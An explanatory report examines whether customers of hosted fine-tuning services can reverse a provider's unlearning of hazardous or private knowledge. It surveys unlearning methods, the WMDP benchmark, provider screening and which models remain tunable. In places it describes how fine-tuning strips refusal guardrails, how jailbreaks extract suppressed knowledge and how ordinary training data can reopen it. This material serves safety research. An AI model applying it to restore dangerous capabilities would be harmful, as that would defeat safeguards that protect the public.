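# Fine-tuning services and hosted models: can customers undo a provider's unlearning?

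## Fine-tuning, unlearning and who holds the weights

Fine-tuning services let an AI company's customers train its language model further on their own data. The customer uploads examples, the company runs the training on its own machines, and the customer then sends requests to the changed model without receiving a copy. In machine unlearning, the company alters a finished model so that it no longer shows certain knowledge, such as dangerous virology or the contents of a private person's emails. If a customer then fine-tunes that model, the training adjusts, or adds to, the same weights that the unlearning adjusted, and it may undo the unlearning.

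### Weights, fine-tuning and adapters

A language model's weights are the numbers it uses to compute, from the text it is given, a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Training adjusts the weights until the model gives high probability to the text in its training data. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion weights. The weights have no separate entries for individual facts, so a developer can't look one up and delete it.

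Fine-tuning starts from the finished weights and continues adjusting them on a much smaller dataset. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide describes the service as training a model on examples for the customer's use case, so that it more reliably produces the style and content the customer wants. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) writes the original weights as $\Phi_0$ and the fine-tuned weights as $\Phi_0 + \Delta\Phi$. Training searches for the change $\Delta\Phi$ that makes the answers in the customer's examples as probable as possible. The search doesn't account for what the provider unlearned earlier, so any protection against undoing the unlearning has to come from outside it.

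Changing all the weights for each customer is expensive, because every customer then needs a separate copy of the whole model. Hu and colleagues proposed low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, as a cheaper way. It leaves each original weight matrix $W_0$ frozen and adds a correction, the product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, with $r$ far smaller than $d$ or $k$. In GPT-3, a square matrix with 12,288 rows holds about 151 million weights, while $B$ and $A$ together hold 98,304 when $r = 4$. $B$ starts at zero, so the model at first behaves exactly as it did before, and training changes only $B$ and $A$.

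This small set of extra weights is the customer's adapter. For GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut the file stored for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, and they estimated that a hundred customised models would take about 354 gigabytes instead of 35 terabytes. Because adapters are so small, one base model can serve many customers at once. The provider's unlearned base model stays intact under every adapter, and the provider can detach an adapter at any time, but the customer uses the base model and adapter combined.

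### Refusing and forgetting

Most of the safety behaviour that users notice comes from refusal training, in which the developer trains a model to decline certain requests. The knowledge needed to answer those requests stays in the weights. A policy brief from Stanford HAI (2024), the university's institute for human-centred AI, describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned an OpenAI model through the company's own service for $0.20. The resulting model complied with a broad range of harmful requests, including kinds that the training examples had not covered. The researchers concluded that fine-tuning had removed the guardrails and exposed what the model could already do, rather than teaching it new behaviour.

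Unlearning aims to remove the underlying knowledge from the model. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) takes its definition from earlier work on machine learning. The developer splits the training data into a forget set, whose influence should be removed, and a retain set, which is everything else. The ideal result is a model that behaves as if the developer had trained it from scratch on the retain set alone. Retraining a large model this way is too expensive, so nobody has the ideal model to compare with. The looser working goal is that the model should no longer hold the content of the forget set and should keep the rest.

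Providers have three main reasons to want unlearning, according to Qiu and colleagues. Models memorise personal information that outsiders can extract, which raises problems under data protection rules such as the "right to be forgotten". Copyrighted text in the training data exposes providers to lawsuits. And some of what models learn can help people do serious harm.

Fine-tuning services strengthen the case for unlearning personal data. *Sleeping Secrets* (2026) found that one round of fine-tuning GPT-2, OPT and Qwen3 models on text they had generated themselves raised the recovery of private associations by 6 to 21 percentage points, although nobody had supplied the private records again. The effect was much weaker in models that had first undergone explicit unlearning. A provider that sells fine-tuning therefore cannot assume that personal data is safe if it does nothing.

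The reason for unlearning affects how well anyone can specify the task. When a named person asks for deletion, the provider may know which documents to put in the forget set. With a capability such as weapons-related biology, as McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, point out, developers often do not know which training documents gave rise to it. The forget set is then only a sample of text that represents the unwanted knowledge, and the retain set a sample of the uses the developer wants to protect. McKinney and colleagues state the general objective for this case as

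$$\max_{\theta}\; L_F(\theta)\;-\;\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_R}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x),\,p_{\theta}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

Here $\theta_0$ and $\theta$ are the weights before and after unlearning. $L_F$ is the loss on the forget set, which rises as the model gives that text lower probability. A common measure of loss is the negative logarithm of the probability. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.11, and one that gives it 0.25 has a loss of about 1.39. The second term is a penalty that grows as the model's outputs on the retain set $D_R$ drift from what they were before unlearning. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and equals zero when they match. The number $\gamma$ sets how much damage to ordinary behaviour the developer will accept in return for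 more forgetting. *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) uses a common variant that replaces the penalty with the model's ordinary loss on the retain set.

Both versions score the model's outputs at its current weights. A model can score equally well whether the knowledge has been removed or only suppressed by a small change that keeps it from reaching the output. McKinney and colleagues treat resistance to later fine-tuning as a separate property, which they have to test for after the optimisation. The survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) still lists guarantees of forgetting among the field's persistent challenges.

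### Three arrangements

Suppressed knowledge may return through training, depending partly on the model, but whether a user benefits from its return also depends on who holds the weights at each moment.

The provider has most control when it runs the training and keeps the resulting model. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls the customer's position black-box access, meaning that the customer can only upload data and observe outputs. The provider sees everything in between. Microsoft, for example, automatically checks training data for harmful content on its Azure service and fails the job if it finds too much. After training, it tests the model for harmful responses before the customer can deploy it. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) lists moderation of the model's use alongside these two checks. The provider can also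 alter the weights after the customer's training, for instance by reapplying its unlearning, and it can end the service. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page gives a timetable for closing the company's self-serve fine-tuning platform and states that customers' fine-tuned models will answer requests only until OpenAI retires the base models.

Other hosts train a model on the customer's data and then give the customer the weights, either as a complete model or as an adapter. An adapter is useless without its base model, so handing one over makes sense mainly when the base is open-weight, meaning anyone can download it. Before the customer receives the weights, the host can inspect the data and test the trained model, just as a provider can. Afterwards, the customer can copy the model and train it further on data the host never sees.

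Users of an open-weight model may not need a host. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) notes that people who have the weights can get around moderation by changing the model directly, and that input and output filters cannot prevent this. The developer therefore has to build any protection into the weights before release.

| | Provider trains and keeps the weights | Host trains, then hands the weights over | User has the weights from the start |
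|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect the training data | Provider | Host, for its own job only | User only |
| Test the tuned model | Provider, before and during service | Host, until the hand-over | User only |
| Change the weights again | Provider | Host until the hand-over, then the customer | User |
| Stop service | Provider | Nobody but the customer, after the hand-over | Nobody but the user |

The left-hand column lists what a provider can do, but a provider may do these things badly or not at all. For example, a data check that looks for hateful or violent text may well miss a dataset that restores unlearned biology knowledge.

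### Unlearning just before serving

The most influential proposal for using these powers came from Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*. WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is a public test of 3,668 multiple-choice questions, with 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. Because publishing a test of dangerous knowledge would spread that knowledge, the team asked instead about its precursors, neighbours and components, and removed questions that experts flagged as sensitive.

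Li and colleagues withheld 122 biology questions, which let them check the proxy. Models scored about as well on the withheld questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. This is decent support for the biology part (WMDP-Bio), which much of the later evidence about relearning relies on. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but that one with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working plan.

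The team also proposed an unlearning method, RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning). It follows the two-part structure of the general objective but acts on the model's activations, the intermediate values inside the network, instead of its output probabilities. One term pushes the activations on hazardous text away from their usual values, and the other keeps those on harmless text unchanged. An early version of the paper reports results for a forerunner called CUT. On Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, CUT lowered accuracy on WMDP-Bio from 65.5% to 29.3%, while the score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. The MMLU losses were concentrated in subjects close to the target, with accuracy on virology questions falling from 52.4% to 22.9%, no better than guessing.

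Li and colleagues meant unlearning mainly for closed-weight models. They argue that refusal training fails once someone finds a prompt that gets past it, whereas the same prompt would extract little from a model that lacks the knowledge. To guard against customers who misuse a fine-tuning endpoint, they say, the provider can run the unlearning after the customer's training and before serving the model. They suggest that the provider also keep the unrestricted model for virologists, security professionals and others with a legitimate need, and approve users only after checking their identity and intentions, as banks do with new clients.

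This proposal depends mostly on the order of the steps. If the provider trains on the customer's data, then unlearns, then serves the model, anything the training brought back has to survive a fresh round of unlearning. If the provider unlearns once, then trains and serves, no later step removes what the training brought back. The paper's threat model covers only the first order. Li and colleagues set aside fine-tuning after unlearning as a problem for open-weight models, arguing that closed providers can always unlearn immediately before serving. They can, but each customer's model then needs its own round of unlearning, which adds cost and damages neighbouring knowledge, possibly including the skill the customer paid to train.

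In their one test of what happens otherwise, they unlearned hazardous knowledge from Mistral-7B, another small open-weight model, then fine-tuned it on cybersecurity text. Its score on the cybersecurity questions recovered. Earlier, they had tested models unlearned with the same method using linear probes, simple classifiers that predict answers from a model's activations. The probes did only slightly better than chance, which the team took as a sign that the information was not merely hidden. The fine-tuning result casts doubt on that interpretation but doesn't refute it. The early version of the paper is inconsistent about which text they used for fine-tuning. The description of the experiment names the retain corpus, but the caption to its results names the forget set. If it was the forget set, the model may have learned the material again from that text.

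That ambiguity bears on the central question of whether a customer without direct access to the weights can still restore what the provider unlearned. Such a customer chooses the training data, within the limits of the provider's checks, and later writes the requests to the tuned model. Knowledge counts as restored only if the upload did not contain it, so that the model must have drawn on what the unlearning left behind. A customer who uploads the hazardous text itself has taught the model that text and gained a convenient way to query it. The recovered knowledge also has to reach the customer, so the tuned model must still show it after the provider's own testing and any further training.

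## What happens to a fine-tuning job, and which models still accept one

A customer starts a fine-tuning job by choosing from the models the provider offers. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* describes the steps on Azure, the company's cloud, where customers can tune some of OpenAI's closed-weight models and a few open-weight ones. Microsoft also specifies which kinds of training each model accepts. Ordinary users in the customer's organisation can run the training, but only someone with an owner's role can deploy the tuned model.

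OpenAI customers can also start a job from a model they tuned earlier, so they can spread their training over several jobs. If the provider judges each upload separately, each check covers only part of the data used to tune the final model.

Microsoft runs the fine-tuning service on Azure but didn't develop the OpenAI models offered there. If OpenAI had unlearned something from GPT-4.1, Microsoft would receive the customer's data, run the training and store the result. To repeat the unlearning after fine-tuning, Microsoft would need OpenAI's method and forget set, or OpenAI would need access to the tuned weights.

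### Uploading the data

For supervised fine-tuning, the customer uploads a text file of example conversations, one per line. A conversation usually contains an instruction about the model's role, a user's message and the reply the model should learn to give. The customer writes all of it and can mark individual replies for the training to skip. Microsoft requires at least ten examples, suggests starting with 50 carefully written ones, and recommends hundreds or thousands for good results.

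Each file must be smaller than 512 megabytes, which is enough for roughly a thousand novels. Google accepts up to a million text-only examples, according to a copy of its documentation, *About supervised fine tuning for Gemini models*. Nobody could read that much text for every customer, so providers have to automate their screening.

Azure's first automatic check covers only the file's format, encoding and size. Microsoft screens separately for harmful content and can refuse the job if it finds any. It has access to every example but has to guess the customer's purpose. A file of microbiology questions could come from a textbook publisher or from someone hoping to restore what the developer made the model unlearn, and the two files might look much the same.

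### Three kinds of training

Microsoft's sample data for supervised fine-tuning teaches a chatbot to give sarcastic answers to questions such as who wrote the *Odyssey*. The model can already answer these questions, so the examples mainly change its tone. OpenAI has also promoted fine-tuning as a way to add to a model's knowledge for a particular task. The same service can therefore teach a model new material or change how it uses its existing knowledge, and the provider can't tell from the type of job which will happen.

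In direct preference optimisation, the customer supplies a better and a worse reply to each prompt, and training makes the better reply more probable relative to the worse one.

In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer supplies prompts and a grader but doesn't have to write answers. The model writes its own, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* explains that customers of Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosted models, can write the grader as ordinary code or use another model as a judge. Microsoft (2026) added three versions of GPT-4.1 as possible judges on Azure in April.

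For a reinforcement job, the provider has to inspect the grader as well as the uploaded prompts, because the prompts might look harmless and include no answers while the grader determines what the model learns to produce. The provider runs the training, so it can also examine the answers the model writes during it. If the grader contained no reference answers, such a job would also give fairly clean evidence that knowledge had returned, since the upload would not have taught the model the material. But the method can only reward answers that the model sometimes produces, so if unlearning has left it unable to produce a correct answer, there is no correct answer to reinforce.

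Customers can also set how many times training passes through their data and how large the adjustments are, or accept the defaults. While a supervised job runs, they can watch the loss and the share of tokens that the model predicts correctly. These figures measure only how well the model fits the customer's own examples. A job could restore unlearned virology knowledge without any sign in them, so the provider has to test for that separately.

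### The size of an adapter

Microsoft uses LoRA for these jobs, so a customer's training produces a small adapter instead of a new copy of the model. OpenAI and Google don't publish the dimensions of their current models, but GPT-3's are known and give a sense of the proportions. Google's documentation offers adapter sizes of 1, 2, 4 and 8 for Gemini. Suppose these numbers correspond to LoRA's rank $r$, and take the largest. For a GPT-3 matrix with 12,288 rows and 12,288 columns, the two thin matrices together hold

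$$2 \times 8 \times 12{,}288 = 196{,}608$$

weights. GPT-3 has 96 layers. If the provider adapts two such matrices in each layer, the adapter covers 192 matrices and contains

$$192 \times 196{,}608 = 37{,}748{,}736$$

weights. That is about 0.02% of the model's 175 billion, or one adapter weight for every 4,600 in the model. At two bytes per weight, the adapter takes up about 75 megabytes, against 350 gigabytes for the full model.

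A 75-megabyte adapter can't hold much of a large model's knowledge, but if the knowledge is still in the base model, the adapter only has to make it available again.

### Testing, serving and retirement

After each pass through the data, Azure saves a checkpoint, a complete working version of the tuned model. The customer can deploy any of the last three checkpoints or start another job from one. They can also pause a job that is tuning an OpenAI model and deploy the partly tuned model, but only after Microsoft has completed its safety evaluations.

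The tests are Microsoft's last opportunity to refuse a model before anyone uses it. If the customer has chosen automatic deployment, the model goes into service as soon as the job succeeds. The tests would reveal the return of unlearned knowledge only if the provider included questions on the unlearned subject. A customer's own evaluation does not replace these tests. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* describes an automatic evaluation after training, but the customer decides whether to include it. AWS's *Fine-tune Amazon Nova models with reinforcement fine-tuning* explains that customers can likewise compare the tuned model's answers with those of the base model.

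Once the model is in service, the customer writes the requests, and the provider can monitor them or withdraw access. Microsoft charges an hourly hosting fee even if the customer sends no requests, and it deletes a deployment after 15 days without one. It keeps the tuned model, which the customer can deploy again or delete. Customers can't delete a tuned Gemini model from Google's registry, which Google's documentation lists as a known issue. Providers may therefore hold tuned weights long after anyone last used them. If a provider later discovers a new way for unlearned knowledge to return, it can test those models for it.

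A tuned model can also be retired later than its base. Under Microsoft's published Azure schedule, the standard GPT-4.1 was due to retire on 14 October 2026. Existing customers can keep training it until at least 14 April 2027, and Microsoft will serve their tuned versions until 14 October 2027. If a developer improves unlearning in its newer models, users of these older ones would not benefit unless the developer applied the improvement to them separately.

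### OpenAI closes its service

OpenAI opened its self-serve fine-tuning service in August 2023 with GPT-3.5, and thousands of organisations then trained hundreds of thousands of models. OpenAI later added GPT-4o, which developers on every paid tier could fine-tune for $25 per million training tokens. Small customers could then train one of the leading closed-weight models without a special agreement.

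OpenAI is now withdrawing that access in stages. On 7 May 2026, it stopped accepting jobs from organisations that had never run one. On 2 July, it also excluded organisations that hadn't used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. It will stop accepting new jobs from the remaining customers on 6 January 2027. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, their mini versions and all fine-tuned versions of these models will shut down on 14 January. A customer who starts a job just before the January cut-off will have little more than a week to use the result.

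Even customers who still have access can fine-tune only a few models. A developer reported in a forum thread from May, *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, that OpenAI offered supervised tuning only for versions of GPT-4.1 and reinforcement tuning only for o4-mini, a small reasoning model. OpenAI scheduled o4-mini and GPT-4.1 nano to shut down on 23 October, along with their tuned versions. If the developer's account was complete, that leaves only GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini available for tuning.

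OpenAI attributes the shutdown to falling demand. Sawers (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, quotes an email in which OpenAI told developers that newer models follow instructions and formats much better and that prompting is now cheaper and faster, so "we're seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning". Consultants and developers quoted by Sawers gave similar explanations, but the article appeared on the blog of Tessl, which sells tools for building around models and so benefits from the shift.

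Some of OpenAI's customers suspected other commercial motives. In *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a developer wondered whether the company wanted to save money, and a participant in the May thread suggested a shortage of computing power. Neither OpenAI's notice nor the quoted email mentions safety or gives any reason to think the closure was a response to relearning.

### What customers can still tune in December 2026

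Azure continues to accept jobs on models that OpenAI is retiring. In February, davevoutila (2026) told Microsoft customers in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* that Azure would be the only place to tune those two models from April. Microsoft has since extended the earliest end date for training by about six months, to 1 April 2027, but only for existing customers. For retiring models in general, Microsoft defines existing customers by individual Azure subscription, so an organisation's access doesn't carry over to a new subscription.

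Microsoft also offers reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5, a more capable model. In May, Microsoft (2026) moved this from preview to general availability but kept an approval requirement, so it can turn customers away before they upload anything. OpenAI will shut down GPT-5 on its own service on 11 December 2026, and Azure is scheduled to retire the standard version in February 2027.

Google has extended tuning to newer models more gradually. In April, a customer with a production service on a tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro asked in *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models* when they could move to the newer series, since Google didn't offer supervised tuning for it. By mid-June, StreamingMeme's *Google Cloud opens supervised fine-tuning for Gemini 3.5 Flash and Pro* (2026), a summary of Google's documentation, listed Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as tunable,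 alongside the 2.5 series. The "Pro" in its headline refers to Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Ordinary customers may not have been able to use every model on that list. In *Allowlist request*, another customer complained in June that only the 2.5 models appeared in Google's console, and asked for special access to 3.1 Flash-Lite. The list has probably shrunk since. In *Supervised fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro endpoints*, a customer cited a shutdown date of 17 October 2026 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and asked whether tuned versions would stop then too.

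Amazon mainly offers its own models for fine-tuning. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* listed Nova 2 Lite and the older Nova Lite, Micro and Pro in June, and AWS still listed them in July. Of these, only Nova 2 Lite accepts reinforcement fine-tuning, with up to 20,000 prompts. Amazon also sells Nova Forge, a service for deeper customisation. In its report on Nova Forge, VentureBeat cited Amazon's claim that Nova 2 Lite matched or beat Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, on 13 of 15 benchmarks.

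Amazon's list also includes one Anthropic model, the March 2024 version of Claude 3 Haiku, in a single American region. Sawers notes that companies can still tune Claude through Amazon, but the list limits this to that one model and region.

Mistral has moved away from self-serve tuning. Its *Fine-tuning API (legacy)* and its guide for text and vision models both carry a warning that the company no longer actively supports the feature. Mistral now promotes Forge, a training platform for businesses and governments. When Forge launched in March, VentureBeat reported that Mistral considers fine-tuning through a cloud service inadequate for serious business use.

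The table gives the position in early December 2026, with the month of the latest evidence for each entry.

| Provider | Closed-weight models open to tuning | Who can start a job | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | Active existing customers, until 6 January 2027 | November 2026 for dates, May for the range of models |
| Microsoft, older OpenAI models | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, the GPT-4.1 family, o4-mini | Existing customers, until at least April 2027 | June 2026 |
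| Microsoft, GPT-5 | GPT-5, by reinforcement only | Customers Microsoft approves | May 2026 |
| Microsoft, its own models | MAI models | Azure customers; full terms unclear | Ignite conference, 2026 |
| Google | Gemini 3.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, possibly some 2.5 models | Google Cloud customers, perhaps with approval for some models | June 2026 for the list |
| Amazon | Nova 2 Lite, Nova Lite, Micro and Pro; Claude 3 Haiku | Bedrock customers | July 2026 |
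| Mistral | Self-serve tuning no longer actively supported | Larger customers can use Forge instead | August 2026 |

None of these lists includes a current flagship from OpenAI or Anthropic. OpenAI confirmed that it would add no models to its platform during the closure. The most recent OpenAI model that customers can tune on Azure is GPT-5, which OpenAI now recommends replacing with GPT-6.1 Sol. Google's June list doesn't include Gemini 4, its current flagship, but this evidence is less certain because the list is six months old.

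Microsoft has taken a different approach with MAI, its in-house family of models. The Decoder's *Build 2026* (2026) reported in June that developers could fine-tune the models' weights, and that Microsoft had introduced Frontier Tuning, a reinforcement method for adapting them to a company's own work. The family includes MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model with a trillion weights, of which it uses 35 billion at a time. The Decoder judged its published results roughly level with those of DeepSeek V3.2, an open-weight Chinese model, so it was already well behind the best closed-weight models.

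At its Ignite conference later in the year, Microsoft announced MAI Licensed Weights. RBC-Ukraine's *Microsoft кидає виклик GPT і Claude* reports that businesses train the models on confidential data and run them in a private environment within Azure. The weights would stay on Microsoft's machines, but Microsoft might still have less control than a provider has over an ordinary fine-tuning job. If the privacy terms prevent Microsoft from reading the data or testing the tuned model, it can't use those checks to detect whether unlearned knowledge has returned.

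## Why further training brings back unlearned knowledge

The common unlearning methods often only suppress knowledge, because nothing in their objectives requires the model to delete it.

### How the main methods work

*K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning in AI agents, sorts current methods into two families. One leaves the weights unchanged and intervenes while the model runs, for instance by editing its activations, so the knowledge may well remain in the weights. The other changes the weights, but its methods use the model's answers to held-out questions as sufficient evidence of what knowledge remains. Three methods from the second family appear throughout the research on relearning.

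Gradient difference is the simplest. It is the variant of the general objective that uses the model's ordinary loss on the retain set instead of the KL penalty. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, write its objective as

$$L_{\mathrm{GD}} = -L_F + \alpha L_R$$

Here $L_F$ and $L_R$ are the losses on the forget and retain sets, and $\alpha$ is the weight on the retain loss. Training minimises the total, which raises the forget loss because $L_F$ has a minus sign. With $\alpha = 0$, the method becomes plain gradient ascent.

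The forget loss has no upper limit, which makes gradient ascent unstable. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, show that it keeps pushing just as hard after the correct answer has become very improbable. The model drifts further and further from its original state and soon produces gibberish. Their alternative, negative preference optimisation (NPO), minimises

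$$L_{\mathrm{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_F}\left[\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)\right], \qquad r = \frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)}$$

The ratio $r$ compares the probability that the model now gives to the unwanted answer $y$ with the probability it gave before unlearning, and $\beta$ is a positive number that the developer chooses. NPO pushes in the same direction as gradient ascent, but it multiplies the push from each example by

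$$w = \frac{2r^\beta}{1 + r^\beta}$$

At the start, $r = 1$ and $w = 1$. With $\beta = 1$, $w$ falls to about 0.02 once the answer is a hundredth as probable as before, so the push has almost stopped.

This fading makes NPO much more stable. Zhang and colleagues tested it on TOFU, a benchmark of question-and-answer pairs about 200 invented authors. Because the authors are invented, researchers can train a comparison model that never saw some of them. When the task was to forget 10% of the authors, only NPO combined with a retain loss gave answers that a statistical test could not distinguish from the comparison model's, while keeping most of the model's other abilities. But $w$ depends only on the probability of the answer. Once that probability is low, NPO makes little further change to the model, including to any weights that still store the fact.

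RMU, which the team behind the WMDP test proposed, works on activations instead. Write $h_\theta(t)$ for the activations at one chosen layer when the model reads token $t$. RMU minimises

$$L_{\mathrm{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_F}\Big[\tfrac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t\in x}\lVert h_\theta(t) - c\,\mathbf{u}\rVert^2\Big] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_R}\Big[\tfrac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t\in x}\lVert h_\theta(t) - h_{\theta_0}(t)\rVert^2\Big]$$

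where $|x|$ is the number of tokens in text $x$, $\mathbf{u}$ is a random direction that stays fixed during training, and $c$ is a scaling factor. The first term drives all hazardous text towards the same large, meaningless value, while the second protects harmless text. On Yi-34B, an open-weight model, Li and colleagues lowered accuracy on WMDP-Bio from 75.3% to 30.7% with RMU, while MMLU fell only from 72.6% to 70.6%.

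They suggest that the method works because later layers can't process the inflated activations. They changed the weights in only three layers, the chosen one and the two before it, so every later layer keeps its original weights and any hazardous knowledge they hold. Those later layers just no longer receive usable input on that subject.

This also helps explain why linear probes found almost nothing in these models. A probe reads activations, so it can't detect knowledge in the weights that never reaches the activations. Deeb and Roger point out that jailbreaks, prompts written to get past a model's safeguards, still extract the knowledge. Li and colleagues encountered a form of relearning while developing RMU. They collected biology and cybersecurity texts for retain sets, but got better results with general Wikipedia text, because material too close to the forget set taught the model what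 they were trying to remove.

### Where the knowledge stays

Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, looked for the part of the model that unlearning changes. Each layer of a language model contains a block that works somewhat like a store of facts. It holds many value vectors $\mathbf{v}_i$, which contain information, and computes a coefficient $m_i$ for each from the input. Its output is the weighted sum

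$$\sum_i m_i\,\mathbf{v}_i$$

so a fact can disappear from the output because its value vector has changed or because its coefficient has. A separate mechanism, attention, moves information between positions in the text.

Researchers unlearned ten well-known concepts from each of two open-weight models, LLaMA2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B, using gradient difference and a version of direct preference optimisation. They then restored the original value vectors, coefficients or attention outputs, a few layers at a time, and scored how closely the model's outputs matched the original's, from 0 (no recovery) to 1 (a perfect match). Restoring the value vectors gave a score below 0.001, while restoring the coefficients in just the last two or three layers gave 0.8 or more. With both coefficients and attention outputs restored, the score peaked above 0.9. The unlearned model's value vectors were still in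 place, so they must have contained nearly everything needed to reproduce the original answers.

These restoration experiments used a small sample of twenty concepts and didn't cover RMU or NPO. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar pattern using a different method. For the same input, activations before and after unlearning were very similar through the first two-thirds of the layers, then diverged sharply near the output.

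Unlearning may suppress knowledge without erasing it because suppression takes less training. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small models on an artificial grammar in which each symbol could expand in several ways, for example six, then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only three of the six. The models soon almost stopped producing the other three, but they could still interpret them in a text and use them to predict what came next. That ability faded only after orders of magnitude more training.

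The two kinds of forgetting also depend differently on the learning rate $\eta$, which sets the size of each update. Suppression comes from updates that all push the weights the same way, so after $t$ steps the weights have moved by about $\eta t$. Luo and colleagues attribute erasure, the slower kind, to random variation between batches. These random pushes partly cancel, so the movement grows only as $\eta\sqrt{t}$. If the learning rate is ten times smaller, suppression should therefore take ten times as many steps and erasure a hundred times as many. Their measurements at three learning rates fitted this pattern.

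They found the same order of events in a model trained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone. It stopped writing French well before the hundredth step. French returned immediately if they reintroduced it before the model's internal representation of it decayed, but relearning became much harder after the decay. These experiments show that a model can lose a behaviour completely long before it loses the ability behind it. None of them used an unlearning method, so they don't show how long NPO or RMU would take to erase anything.

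### A toy example

A simple example shows why it matters which part of a model the unlearning changed. Suppose a model stores a hundred facts, each with strength $v = 1$, and all of them reach the output through one shared gate $g = 1$. The output for each fact is $gv$, where 1 means the model states the fact correctly and 0 means it shows no knowledge of it.

The provider suppresses the facts by lowering $g$ to 0.05. All hundred outputs fall to 0.05, so a test of the model's answers would find almost nothing. A customer then trains the model on five of the facts, with loss $(gv - 1)^2$ averaged over the five. With every $v$ fixed at 1, the slope of the loss with respect to $g$ is $2(g-1)$, and a step of size 0.1 gives

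$$g_{\text{new}} = g - 0.1 \times 2(g - 1) = g + 0.2(1 - g)$$

Each step closes a fifth of the remaining gap between $g$ and 1. The gate rises to 0.24 after one step and 0.69 after five. After ten, it stands at

$$g = 1 - 0.95 \times 0.8^{10} \approx 0.90$$

The other 95 facts use the same gate, so they return to 0.90 as well, although the customer's data didn't mention them.

Fixing the $v$'s simplifies the arithmetic, but the result doesn't depend on it. If training can change the five $v$'s too, the first step moves the gate by 0.19 and each $v$ by only 0.0019, because the gate affects all five examples while each $v$ affects only one, through a nearly closed gate. After ten steps, $g$ is about 0.87, so the other 95 facts still return almost fully.

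Suppose instead that the provider had removed the facts by setting every $v$ to 0 and leaving $g$ at 1. Before the customer's training, the outputs would be about the same as in the previous case, or slightly lower. If the customer trains each of the five $v$'s on its own loss with the same step size, they rise to about 0.89 after ten steps. The other 95 stay at 0, and changing $g$ can't raise their outputs, because any $g$ multiplied by 0 is 0.

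Deeb and Roger give a formal definition of removal that fits this case. Take a question whose answer nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Unlearning has removed the answer if the resulting weights would have been the same, apart from chance, had the true answer been the other one. If $Y$ is the answer, $\theta$ the trained weights and $U$ the unlearning process, this means

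$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Lowering the gate fails this condition, because the stored strengths still carry the answers.

Nobody can calculate this quantity for a real model, so Deeb and Roger use a test much like the toy example. They unlearn a set of independent facts, train the model on some of them and check whether it recovers the rest. For facts learned in pretraining, this training restored at least 88% of the original accuracy with every unlearning method they tried, which suggests something like a shared gate.

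A poor recovery is harder to interpret. If each of the hundred facts had its own closed gate, training on five would open only five, and the facts would seem to have been removed even though every $v$ was still 1. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that their test may miss facts that a model hides in separate places. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports a more encouraging result. After researchers retrained an unlearned model on two of five topics for 1,000 steps, it answered only 9 of 60 questions on the other three. The unlearning may have removed the knowledge, or it may have hidden each topic separately.

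### Why harmless data can have the same effect

The customer in the toy example trained on five of the unlearned facts, but examples from outside the forget set can also open the gate. Let $L_a$ be the loss on a forgotten fact and $L_b$ the loss on an example in the customer's data. One small training step on the example changes the loss on the forgotten fact by approximately

$$\Delta L_a \approx -\eta\,\nabla L_a \cdot \nabla L_b$$

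Each gradient $\nabla L$ describes how the loss changes with each weight. If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on the example also makes the forgotten fact more probable, even when the example doesn't contain it. In the suppressed toy model, every fact's gradient acts on the same gate, so the dot product is large. In the version with the facts removed, the gradients of different facts have no weights in common, so the dot product is zero.

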